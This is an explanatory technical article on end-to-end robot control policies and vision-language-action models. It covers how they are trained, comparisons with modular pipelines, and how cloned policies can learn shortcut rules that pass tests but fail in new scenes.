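# Inspecting and verifying what end-to-end robot control policies have learned

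## What an end-to-end robot policy is

A robot's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into its next movement. For decades, engineers wrote that rule as a chain of separate programs for finding objects, planning, and driving the motors. An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with one neural network, trained as a whole to map sensor readings directly to robot actions. The most prominent kind today is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs motor commands. Robots with such policies fold laundry and clear tables, but their engineers cannot look up why a robot moved as it did, because what the network learned is spread over millions or billions of numerical weights.

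Inspecting a policy means finding out what its behaviour depends on and what the network computes to produce an action. Verifying it means showing, by test or by proof, that its behaviour meets a stated requirement.

### One task, two designs

A robot arm might be at a table with a can of soup, some other groceries and a basket when someone types "put the soup in the basket".

A modular pipeline is a controller built from separate stages with defined outputs between them. The perception stage takes the camera image and outputs the can's pose (its position and orientation), such as upright, 42 centimetres in front of the arm's base and 10 to the left. A grasp planner uses that pose to choose a grasp, which fixes where the two fingers close, from which side and how far apart they start. A motion planner then computes a path, the series of arm positions that brings the gripper to the can and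 then to the basket without hitting the table. Finally, a motor controller converts the path into joint commands many times a second. If the can lands on the floor, an engineer can check these outputs to find which stage failed. A pose that is three centimetres off suggests a fault in perception, while a correct pose with a path that clips the rim of the basket suggests a fault in the motion planner.

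The end-to-end policy has no such list. In the version of the task that researchers commonly run in simulation, the policy takes in two camera images (one of the table, one from the wrist), the arm's own position readings and the typed sentence. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions for the robot to carry out. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a VLA of the same name whose chunks each hold 50 actions. The robot receives these at 50 per second, so one chunk covers about a second of movement. Each action is a list of numbers. On the two-armed wheeled robots in that paper, the list has 18 or 19 entries, for the arm joints, grippers, base speed and torso height.

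Even this end-to-end policy relies on a simple conventional controller to drive the motors. The network outputs a target for each joint, and the controller moves the joint towards it. The system has no path planner or collision check between the network and the controller, and no variable labelled "pose of the can". The network may or may not compute something equivalent internally, and only experiments can settle which.

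### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies come from imitation learning, and specifically from behaviour cloning, which fits a network to recorded human actions. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer logs the camera images and the commands. A tutorial by NVIDIA for a task much like the soup can, moving an apple onto a plate, uses 400 such recordings, which an operator makes in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to maximise

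$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

Here o is the observation at time t, ℓ is the instruction, and a is the chunk of actions the human gave from that moment on. Training makes the human's actions across all the recordings as probable as possible, given what the cameras showed and the instruction. No term in the formula stands for a can, a basket or success. The objective measures only how well the network matches the recorded commands, whatever cues it uses to do so.

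Reinforcement learning instead lets the robot attempt the task, scores each attempt with a reward, and adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers often add it after imitation learning. The company Physical Intelligence did this for specialist versions of its π*0.6 model that fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

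When a policy trained by imitation controls the robot, its errors can compound. This doesn't happen in an open-loop test, where the policy predicts actions from images recorded while a skilled human operated the robot, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. In closed loop, the policy's own actions determine the next image. If the gripper drifts two centimetres to the side of anywhere the operators took it, the next image differs slightly from all the training images, so the next action is less reliable and may carry the gripper further off.

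If a policy makes a wrong move with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, the expected number of wrong moves over T steps of recorded data is εT. In closed loop, the worst case is a policy that never recovers, so every step after its first wrong move is also wrong. The expected number of wrong moves then grows roughly as εT²/2 while εT is small. With ε = 0.001 and a run of 500 steps (ten seconds at 50 actions per second), the policy would make half a wrong move on average on the recorded data and about 107 in the worst closed-loop case.

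Real policies usually do better than that, since demonstrations in which the operator makes and corrects mistakes give the network examples of recovery. Chunks also help. A policy that carries out each 50-action chunk to the end makes ten decisions in those 500 steps instead of 500, though the robot then moves for a second at a time without using a fresh image. The problem remains, however. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, describes policies cloned from single-task demonstrations as brittle outside their training conditions. Low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy will control a robot.

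### How a vision-language-action model is built

Researchers who inspect policies often study π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA built for humanoid robots. Each model has about three billion parameters and two main parts.

The larger part is a vision-language model, a network already trained on web data to answer questions about pictures. The smaller part, the action expert, generates the motor commands. π0.5 has 400 million parameters in its image encoder, 2.6 billion in its language model and 300 million in its action expert (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*). GR00T N1.7 has a two-billion-parameter vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, and a 32-layer action generator that also receives the robot's current joint positions and velocities (NVIDIA, 2026).

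The designers start from a vision-language model so that the robot can interpret some words and recognize some objects that no robot demonstration covered. They then add a great deal of other data. Black and colleagues built π0.5 for wheeled robots doing housework, but 97.6 percent of the examples in its first training phase came from other sources, including other robots, laboratory tasks and captioned web images. GR00T N1.7 trained on 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore as they worked. This breadth makes the resulting policy harder to check. The Decoder reports that Physical Intelligence concedes, about a later model, that it can hardly determine which test tasks are new to the model because the dataset is so large and varied.

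Both action experts produce chunks by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into actions in a few steps. They use this method because people do the same task in different ways. If half the operators carried the can to the left of a bowl and half to the right, a network that learned the average of their movements would carry it into the bowl. Flow matching lets the network learn both routes.

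Training works on one recorded chunk at a time. Call it x₁. The training program draws a chunk of pure noise, x₀, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The action expert receives this mixture, the value of t and the vision-language model's encoding of images and instruction, o. Its output v is a guess at the direction from the noise to the human's actions. The loss is

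$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

which is the squared difference between the guessed direction and the true one, averaged over many recordings, noise draws and values of t. (Black and colleagues print the difference with the opposite sign, noise minus action, which does not change the method.) Take a single number from the chunk, on the scale from −1 to 1 that π0.5 uses for its actions. If the operator's command was 0.6 and the noise was −0.2, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the right answer is 0.8.

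When the robot runs, there is no recorded chunk, so the program starts with a chunk of random noise. It then repeatedly uses the action expert to compute a direction and moves the chunk a small step that way. Black and colleagues use ten steps. In the example, ten steps of 0.08 lead from −0.2 to 0.6. Because the starting noise is random, the same images and the same sentence can produce different movements on different runs. A single rollout (one run of the policy on a task, from starting scene to success, failure or time-out) therefore provides very little evidence of how the policy usually behaves.

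### How the instruction reaches the motors

The two models differ in how the word "soup" gets to the action expert. Both are transformers, which split images and text into tokens. Each token is a list of numbers for one image patch or one piece of a word, and the model updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, tokens take in information from other tokens through an operation called attention.

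In π0.5, the action expert runs alongside the vision-language model, layer by layer. At every layer, the action tokens attend to the image, instruction and robot-state tokens, but those tokens do not attend to the action tokens. The action expert therefore has access to the instruction throughout its processing.

GR00T N1.7 runs the vision-language model first and passes the resulting encodings to a separate action generator. The generator alternates between layers in which action tokens attend to one another and cross-attention layers in which they attend to the encodings. Wulff and Cangelosi report that, by default, a mask lets the generator attend to the language tokens only in every fourth layer. An investigator tracing the effect of a word has to look in different places in the two models.

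π0.5 has one more feature that matters here. As Black and colleagues designed it, the model first writes a subtask in plain text, such as "pick up the plate" for the instruction to put away the dishes, and then generates actions from the subtask and not from the original instruction. That gives an engineer one readable output midway. Whether the movement really follows the text is something to test.

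### The benchmark and the policies

Much of the evidence about these models comes from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with 40 tasks in four suites. A simulated arm moves household objects on a table or in a kitchen, and the simulator checks whether the task succeeded. One suite varies the objects' positions, one varies which object the arm must move, and one varies the goal. The fourth, LIBERO-10, has tasks with several steps. Wulff and Cangelosi count 378 demonstrations of ten tasks in the public LIBERO-10 recordings, with about 101,000 time steps in total.

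Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran several policies on it, 250 episodes per suite, after fine-tuning (further training on demonstrations of the tasks in question). π0.5 succeeded in 86 to 93 percent of episodes, depending on the suite. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, ranged from 41 percent on the long tasks to 88 percent on the suite that varies the object. Those two models and three other families supply most of the case material on inspection:

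| Policy | Parameters | How it produces actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | As discrete tokens, like words; the later OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers directly |
| π0.5 | about 3 billion | Flow matching; the action expert attends to the vision-language model at every layer |
| GR00T N1.5 and N1.7 | 3 billion | Flow matching in a separate transformer, with cross-attention |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | Flow matching; layers that attend to the vision-language model alternate with layers that attend only to actions |
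| ACT | 80 million | A network that learned to rebuild recorded chunks from a compact code; takes no instruction |

ACT is not a VLA. Grant and colleagues include it as a control, to see which effects appear in a policy without any language.

The makers of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 have since introduced newer models. Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7 in April 2026, with a four-billion-parameter language model and an 860-million-parameter action expert. In October the company opened a test version of a paid programming interface, similar to those common for language models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers upload data, fine-tune the company's latest models on its computers and run them through a hosted gateway. NVIDIA presented GR00T 2 in November. Unlike N1.7, it predicts the video of the next few seconds together with the movements that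 would produce it. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (2026) reports that NVIDIA promised to release the weights in December.

Research on the internals of policies lags behind because it requires more access. Anyone who can run a model can test its behaviour, but only people with access to the network itself can read or change its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Physical Intelligence has put π0 and π0.5 in a public repository, and NVIDIA has released N1.7, so outsiders study the internals of those models. Their findings may not apply to the models' successors.

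### Three separate questions

To find out whether the policy works, we count how often it puts the soup in the basket over many rollouts under stated conditions. NVIDIA's apple tutorial shows a success rate of 1.0 after a single episode, then recommends running 100 or 1,000 for a meaningful figure.

A high success count does not show what a policy's behaviour depends on. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that put a can of soup in a basket when instructed to, but dropped the can on the floor after they moved the basket five centimetres, even though the instruction was the same and the basket was in plain view. To find out what determined the arm's movement, one has to change the scene, the instruction or the network's activations and observe how the movement changes.

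A guarantee about a policy covers every case within its stated assumptions, including cases no one tested. For example, it might be that the gripper never exceeds a certain speed or never enters the space where a person stands. Such a guarantee need not imply success at the task, since a robot that stands still satisfies both conditions. Experiments that show what the policy depends on do not establish a guarantee, because they cover only the changes the experimenter made. A proof has to cover every image the camera could deliver under the assumptions.

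## Why robots moved from modular pipelines to learned control

A modular pipeline produces a pose, a grasp and a path that engineers can check separately. Developers gave up these separate checks for four main reasons: some tasks are hard to model explicitly, errors pass from stage to stage, the interfaces between stages discard information, and networks improve with pretraining and more data in a way that hand-written code does not. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and the end-to-end policy performs worse in several direct comparisons.

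### The case for a single network

The idea of learned control dates from the 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a three-layer network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction a vehicle should travel to follow the road. After training on simulated road images, it steered a Carnegie Mellon University test vehicle along real roads under certain field conditions. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) cut the training to under five minutes of a human driver's responses. The network could learn to drive a converted Chevy van on dirt tracks, on multilane roads with or without painted lines, and around obstacles, at up to 20 miles per hour. An engineer writing rules would have needed a new description of the road's edge for each type of road.

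Learned control also had a drawback from the start. Pomerleau noted that the network's internal representation differed dramatically depending on the training conditions, so findings about one trained network might not hold for another.

Cloth is the standard example of an object that is hard to model. Six numbers fix the pose of a soup can, and a planner can work out a grasp from them. A crumpled T-shirt can't be described so briefly, because its shape depends on every fold. The camera sees only the top layer, and the planner would need a model of how the fabric slides and bunches when the gripper pulls a corner. Contact is also hard to model, because whether a plug goes into a socket depends on friction and small forces that no camera measures. A policy that copies people needs none of these models. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, built a planning system that beats a leading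 VLA on many tasks, but they propose leaving folding, cable handling and contact-rich work to end-to-end policies. Their system does not yet support tasks that involve opening or closing things.

In driving, judgement was the hard part to model. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the company used to prefer modular software because it was "so much easier to debug", but found human values very hard to write as code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that the network can learn subtle value judgements from examples of real driving.

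Errors in one stage of a pipeline also carry into the next. If four stages each work 95 percent of the time, independently, the whole pipeline works about 81 percent of the time. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) tested on a PR2 robot whether training vision and control jointly works better than training them separately. One of their comparison policies was close to a modular pipeline. They first trained its vision layers to predict the target's pose, then trained its control layers on the predicted pose. That policy succeeded only at the coat-hanger task, which needs comparatively little accuracy.

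Joint training helps because it uses errors in the motor command to adjust the vision layers as well as the control layers, which pushes the vision layers to be accurate where the task needs it. A separately trained detector has a different target, such as a high average score over all the objects in a set of test images, and that score can rise without improving the robot's grasps.

Even a correct output can leave out something the next stage needs. TiPToP looks at the scene once and by default replaces each object with its convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses the points it has for that object. This preserves the shape of a box but fills in the inner curve of a banana, so the planner treats that empty space as solid. In ten simulated attempts to put a banana in a bin, TiPToP failed every time, while π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations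 on the same type of arm, succeeded nine times. Elluswamy argues more generally, in a post quoted in the blog essay *Introduction*, that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined.

Another reason for the move is the data available for training. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained vision-language models to output robot actions so that knowledge from the web could carry over to robot control, and most VLAs since have used the same approach. Car makers are similarly betting on recordings from their customers' vehicles. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a two-step method in which a network first imitates competent drivers and then practises rare, dangerous situations by reinforcement learning, much of it in simulation.

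Pretraining isn't a reason to prefer one network over several, though. TiPToP consists largely of pretrained networks. One estimates depth, one proposes grasps, one outlines the objects, and a vision-language model turns the instruction into a formal goal such as On(crackers, tray). The system needs no robot demonstrations. End-to-end training adds a way to learn from recorded actions, which a pipeline of ready-made parts doesn't use.

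### What developers build now

In manipulation, Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA both build end-to-end policies. Driving companies disagree more openly about this approach. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve has argued since its founding in 2017 for replacing the hand-engineered stack with one network. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its driving software. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules and handled everything from camera input to steering and braking.

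Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, started in 2009 with many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, and has moved to fewer, larger ones. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice-president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. The article includes no test results to support this claim, and Axios points out that the industry standards Waymo wants also protect its head start.

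According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company also trains its driving model end to end instead of returning to a classical pipeline. Learning signals pass back through all the model's components, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the elements of a road map. A separate validation layer on the car then checks each trajectory the model proposes. Understanding AI argues that Waymo and Tesla are more alike than most people assume.

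### The two designs compared

| | Modular pipeline | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Data needs | None from the robot, if the parts come pretrained; people must write the planner and the interfaces | Demonstrations on the type of robot in question, often hundreds of hours |
| Generalisation | To new objects and new sequences of the skills its builders wrote | To scenes and tasks near the training data; hard to say in advance how near |
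| Locating a fault | Compare each stage's output with the real scene | Change the input or the activations and watch the behaviour |
| Testing parts separately | Each stage can have its own test set | The parts have no fixed jobs, so a test of one alone shows little |
| Writing requirements | For each stage and for the whole | For the behaviour of the whole |

Shen and colleagues moved TiPToP to a different arm in a few hours by describing the new arm's geometry and connecting its camera and controller. They added a new skill, wiping a whiteboard, in under a day. They wrote two new logical terms for the planner ("is an eraser" and "is clean"), a wiping action with its conditions and effects, and a controller for the strokes. The planner could then infer that the robot has to pick up the eraser first. Adding wiping to an end-to-end policy usually means recording people wiping and training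 the policy again, and that training can change how it does everything else.

Modular pipelines and learned policies differ just as much in the requirements engineers can set. Shen and colleagues found that tracking errors of less than a centimetre can ruin a grasp, so they tuned the controller to keep the gripper within 5 millimetres of the planned path. This requirement applies to a single stage, and an engineer can test it with no objects on the table. π0.5 has no planned path, so engineers can only set requirements for the resulting movement.

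### Head-to-head results

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) compared the designs in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*. They took a small wheeled robot to six homes it had never been in and told it to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the requested object without exceeding 200 steps or 20 collisions. They ran each method 60 times.

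The modular method builds a top-down map of the home, divided into cells of 5 by 5 centimetres, and marks which cells contain an obstacle or a known type of object. A trained network uses the map to choose where to search, and a conventional planner steers the robot there. The classical method uses the same map but always sends the robot to the nearest unexplored area. In the end-to-end method, a network trained in simulation converts camera images directly into a turn or a step forward.

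| Method | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, with learned search | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10 runs, in one home |
| End-to-end, version used in all six homes | 48% | 23% |

Gervet and colleagues summarise the end-to-end result as a fall from 77 percent success in simulation to 23 percent in the real world, but those figures belong to different policies. They trained four versions and tried each one ten times in a single real home. The two best in simulation, at 77 and 71 percent, never succeeded there. The third, at 61 percent, succeeded once, and the worst, at 48 percent, succeeded three times, so they chose that one for the full trial. Its success rate fell from 48 percent in simulation to 23 percent in that trial. Ten runs per version is few, but choosing the policy with the highest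 simulation score would have meant choosing one that failed all ten.

The main cause is the images. Simulated rooms don't look like real ones, and when Gervet and colleagues moved a network that labels the objects in a picture from simulated to real images, its accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.10 on a standard score. The modular method could use an object detector trained on real photographs and pass only a map to the search network, and a map looks much the same in simulation and reality. The end-to-end policy received the images themselves. Discarding information between modules made the banana task fail, but here it helped the robot by keeping most of the difference in appearance from reaching the search network.

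The result is limited because the study tested only one system of each design, and one of the researchers, Devendra Singh Chaplot, had helped develop the modular method. He had already reported in his thesis, *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021), that such methods consistently beat both alternatives. The end-to-end policy also learned entirely in simulation, whereas current VLAs learn largely from real recordings and so avoid the gap between simulation and the real world.

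A more current comparison is the one between TiPToP and π0.5-DROID. Shen and colleagues gave both systems the same instructions and starting positions in 28 tabletop scenes, five of them simulated:

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| One object, one step, no clutter | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Clutter around the object | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instructions that need interpreting, such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
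| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

The VLA does slightly better on simple tasks and far worse on more complex ones. The results also seem to depend on who ran the trials. On the designers' own robot, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials (70 percent) and the VLA in 9 (23 percent). On a robot at the University of Pennsylvania, operated by a separate team, TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 (56 percent) and the VLA in 27 (36 percent). The tasks were different, so bias need not explain the smaller lead, and members of the Pennsylvania team are also among the paper's authors. Still, the Pennsylvania results are probably the better guide.

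The two systems also fail differently. TiPToP makes one plan and carries it out without observing the scene again, so it cannot retry when a grasp slips. With a set of red cubes, it succeeded in one of five attempts, while π0.5-DROID succeeded in all five. When another object blocked the way or the instruction called for sorting by colour, π0.5-DROID often hovered and retried without making progress. It failed all five attempts at sorting blocks, and TiPToP succeeded in all five.

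Shen and colleagues ran 9,000 episodes on MolmoSpaces, a simulated household benchmark. TiPToP succeeded in 46.1 percent, the best VLA without training data from the benchmark's simulators in 41.3 percent, and π0.5-DROID in 13.6 percent. The best VLA with such data reached 60.1 percent. This is the strongest evidence for end-to-end control in these comparisons, because it shows how well a VLA can perform when its training data match the test. It also suggests that π0.5-DROID scored poorly partly because it was trained on real images and tested on rendered ones, the reverse of the problem in the furniture search.

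*SIMPACT* (2025) describes a system that plans with a vision-language model and tests its plans in a physics simulation before moving. On seven real tasks that need fine control, including one with modelling dough, the system succeeded substantially more often than its baselines, which included π0.5. No system had task-specific training in these tests or in the tabletop trials with TiPToP, which favours planners. A company that wants a robot for one job would collect demonstrations of that job, and neither comparison included a policy trained on such demonstrations.

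The evidence is much weaker for driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that by 2024–2025 end-to-end networks "had begun to outperform modular stacks", but they give no trial of the two designs on the same roads. They do discuss crash figures from Tesla, which reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with its supervised system on, about seven times the 0.7 million for a US benchmark. But the benchmark includes many old cars without modern safety equipment, and the ratio falls to 1.7 when the comparison is with Teslas that people drive themselves. A human supervisor is also ready to take over whenever the system is on, and owners choose when to use it.

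Waymo claims that, over more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars were in serious-injury crashes less than a tenth as often as human drivers. Its figures and Tesla's use different outcomes, baselines and roads, so they don't show which company's cars are safer. They certainly don't show which design is safer, because Waymo's software is not a traditional modular pipeline.

### A readable output does not verify the module behind it

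Shen and colleagues ran a further 173 trials to find where TiPToP fails, and traced each of the 55 failures to a module. Grasping accounted for 31, errors in the reconstructed shapes for 13, the vision-language model for 6 and the planner for 5. This breakdown shows which part to improve first, and nobody could produce the same one for π0.5.

But the breakdown doesn't explain what happened inside each module, and most of the modules are neural networks. In many of the 31 cases, the grasp network had given a high score to a grasp that then failed. Explaining that score is the same kind of problem as explaining why a VLA dropped a can of soup, and in both cases the answer lies in millions of weights. The planner is the exception, because an engineer can follow its written rules step by step.

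People also can't tell that a readable output is wrong just by reading it. In the furniture search, noise in the depth camera could make a doorway look blocked when the robot approached it at an angle. The map then showed a wall, which the planner correctly avoided, so the robot never entered the room. Someone reading the map would notice the error only by comparing it with the house.

Testing the modules separately can also mislead. In simulation, more than half of the modular method's failures came from mislabelled objects. In the real homes, none did, and five of the six failures came from the depth sensor, which had no errors in the simulation. An engineer relying on the simulated tests would have worked on the wrong module. A readable interface gives people something definite to check, but they still have to check it under the conditions in which the robot will work.

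### The visual encoder takes part in the decision

Most end-to-end policies contain a visual encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and an action head, which turns features into movements. If the encoder only described the scene, one could check it alone, like the perception stage of a modular pipeline. In *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the encoder does only that, using a method they call Visual Alignment Testing.

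The method needs two tasks that look alike but require different movements, such as reaching for a mug and reaching for a tin of Spam when both are on the table. The experimenters train one policy end to end on each task. They then freeze the first policy's encoder and train a new action head on top of it for the second task. If an encoder only describes the scene, the first policy's encoder should do as well on the second task as the encoder trained for it. The new head learns from scratch, so it doesn't matter how the first policy's encoder arranges its features, as long as the necessary information is there.

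An encoder trained for one task usually doesn't work as well for another. In one real-world test, the first task was to reach for a soft ball and the second was to pick up the ball and put it in a bucket. A policy trained end to end on the second task succeeded in all 20 runs, but with the encoder from the reaching task it never succeeded. In simulation, reusing an encoder from another task cut success from 54 to 35 percent on fitting nuts onto pegs and from 36 to 10 percent on sorting objects into bins, even with the more capable of two action heads.

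Wang and colleagues back this up with a significance test, which is weaker than it looks. For each test run i they take the absolute difference in success between the two policies, Dᵢ, and compute

$$t = \frac{\hat\mu_D - \delta}{\hat\sigma_D / \sqrt{N}}$$

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences, N is the number of runs, and δ = 0.05 is an allowance for randomness in training. A large t counts as evidence that the encoders are not interchangeable. But an absolute difference counts disagreements in both directions. Two equally good policies that each succeed in half of the runs, independently of each other, would disagree in about half of them and produce a large t as well. The success rates themselves are better evidence, and a drop from 20 out of 20 to zero hardly needs a test.

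Part of the drop may also have occurred because some images were new to the borrowed encoder, since recordings of a robot reaching for a ball presumably don't show the ball in the gripper above a bucket. This problem affects the mug and Spam pair less, and the borrowed encoder led to larger errors there too, though Wang and colleagues measured these only on recorded data and not in closed loop.

They conclude that an encoder trained end to end takes part in the decision, because it keeps the information its task needs and drops the rest. If an encoder ignores the bucket, inspectors therefore cannot tell from testing the encoder alone whether it is faulty or belongs to a policy that never needed a bucket.

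The same study limits the case for pretraining. Wang and colleagues froze four encoders that other researchers had trained on web photographs or video, and compared them with encoders trained end to end on four simulated tasks. Policies with frozen encoders did 42 percent worse on average, but results varied widely. On moving a can, the best frozen encoder reached 92 percent and the worst 29, against 96 for end-to-end training. Letting the pretrained encoders keep learning during robot training recovered most of the loss. With the simplest action head, average success rose from 26 to 61 percent, against 68 for full end-to-end training. The encoders were small, with 11 to 23 million parameters, and each policy learned its task from 200 demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to VLAs with billions of parameters.

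### Hybrid designs

Several groups try to keep some readable outputs without losing the benefits of learning. The simplest way is to separate planning from control. *Gondola* (Chen, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to describe the next step in words and to mark the pixels in the camera images showing the relevant object and its destination. A separate low-level controller then moves the robot. If the robot picks up the wrong cup, an engineer can see whether the planner marked the wrong cup or the controller missed the right one. π0.5 also generates its subtask as text, but it does not mark the object.

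Shen and colleagues propose a version in which the planner calls end-to-end policies as skills. A VLA might open a drawer, the planner would pack it, and the VLA would close it. But the planner needs a description of when each skill will work and what state it will leave behind. A programmer can supply this for a hand-written skill, but for a learned one somebody has to find it by experiment, so the inspection problem remains on a smaller scale.

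Seong and Shim (2024), in *Self-Supervised Interpretable Sensorimotor Learning via Latent Functional Modularity*, put the perception, planning and control stages inside a single network, MoNet, and train them together. MoNet drives a small remote-controlled car along corridors. Its planning module produces a decision vector h, which the control module adds to its own features before computing the steering and throttle. An extra term in the training objective pushes the vectors for similar scenes together and those for different scenes apart. After training, Seong and Shim fit a simple classifier that translates h into labels such as "turn left" or "avoid collision". MoNet outperformed their baselines by 11 to 47 percent on a measure of how specific its behaviour is to each task.

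However, the label only describes the decision and does not control the steering. The control module also receives features directly from perception, so the steering can in principle differ from the labeled decision. The classifier can also choose only from the labels its designers gave it, so it would assign one of them even to a decision that none of them fits.

Hybrid driving systems add a check after the learned model. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, NVIDIA runs an end-to-end policy alongside a classical system with fixed rules, and a monitor hands control to the classical system when confidence drops. Waymo instead uses a validation layer that examines every trajectory. The usefulness of either check depends on what it shares with the model. By Waymo's account, the part of the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so the validation layer could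 miss the same objects as the model's perception unless it has another source of information. Waymo does not say whether it does. NVIDIA's classical system is more independent, but it takes over only when the monitor detects a drop in confidence, and a policy can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

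## How a policy can succeed for the wrong reason

Many rules can match an operator's recorded commands equally well. A cloned policy may learn one that depends on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but not in general. The policy will still pass every test that resembles its training data. Engineers can work out many of these wrong rules from the recordings before running the robot.

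### Rules that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose an operator records 50 demonstrations of putting a soup can in a basket, and the can always starts in the same spot. The rules "go to the can" and "go to that spot" then produce the same movement in every recording. They also have the same error on the held-out validation demonstrations, because the can starts in that spot there too. Another 5,000 recordings like these wouldn't distinguish the two rules, because their movements differ only when the can starts somewhere else.

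If the can is 20 centimetres further right, the first rule brings the gripper to it and the second closes the gripper over empty table. The tester should record where the gripper goes as well as whether the task fails, because a policy that does look for the can may still fumble in an unfamiliar place. The can also has to move far enough for the second rule to miss it. If the fingers open 8 centimetres wide and the can is 7 centimetres wide, both rules will probably still pick it up after a shift of 3 millimetres.

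The recordings usually fit other rules as well:

| Wrong rule | Why it fits the recordings | Scene that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a fixed spot | The can always starts there | Move the can |
| Go to the place 30 centimetres left of the basket | The can and basket always stand the same distance apart | Move only the basket |
| Pick up the only cylinder | No recording has a second can | Add a can of something else |
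| Make this movement whatever the sentence | Operators gave only one instruction in this scene | Ask for a different object |

*CIVIL* (2025) describes a case like the second row, in which a coffee cup always stands beside a bowl and the robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. A fixed release point can also be a shortcut. The policy that dropped the soup on the floor after Grant and colleagues moved the basket behaved as if it had learned one, but confirming that the network stores such a point would require examining its activations.

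The last row has a precise form, which *APT* (2026) derives. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. H(ℓ|v) is the conditional entropy of the instruction, meaning the uncertainty in bits that remains about it once one has seen the image. Then

$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the extra training loss that the best possible policy incurs if it ignores the instruction. If a scene comes with two instructions equally often, the right side is 1 bit. If one of them appears in 99 percent of the recordings, it is 0.08 bits, so using the instruction can barely lower the loss. *APT* also argues that training then drifts towards a rule that uses only the image because it is simpler. This is plausible, but the inequality alone doesn't prove it.

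### Causal confusion and copying the last action

Extra sensor information can create a shortcut. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings almost perfectly. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking.

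To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations of simple control tasks and video games. One policy in each pair also received the previous action, which in the games was drawn as a small symbol on the screen. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. But the policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others in closed loop, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy that received the symbol scored lower than the other policy, even though its validation error was also lower.

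They found the same pattern in another group's driving results. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Their remedy was to train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contained a policy for every guess about which inputs matter. They then ran these policies, or asked an expert about situations where the policies disagreed, and kept the best guess. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ guesses. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) points out that its image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers (512 × 15 × 20), which makes an exhaustive search impossible.

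*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the most common case, in which a policy repeats its previous action. Consecutive commands are nearly identical, so copying is accurate except when something changes, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Removing the previous action from the inputs isn't enough if the policy sees several past images, because, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes, networks commonly recover the action from those images.

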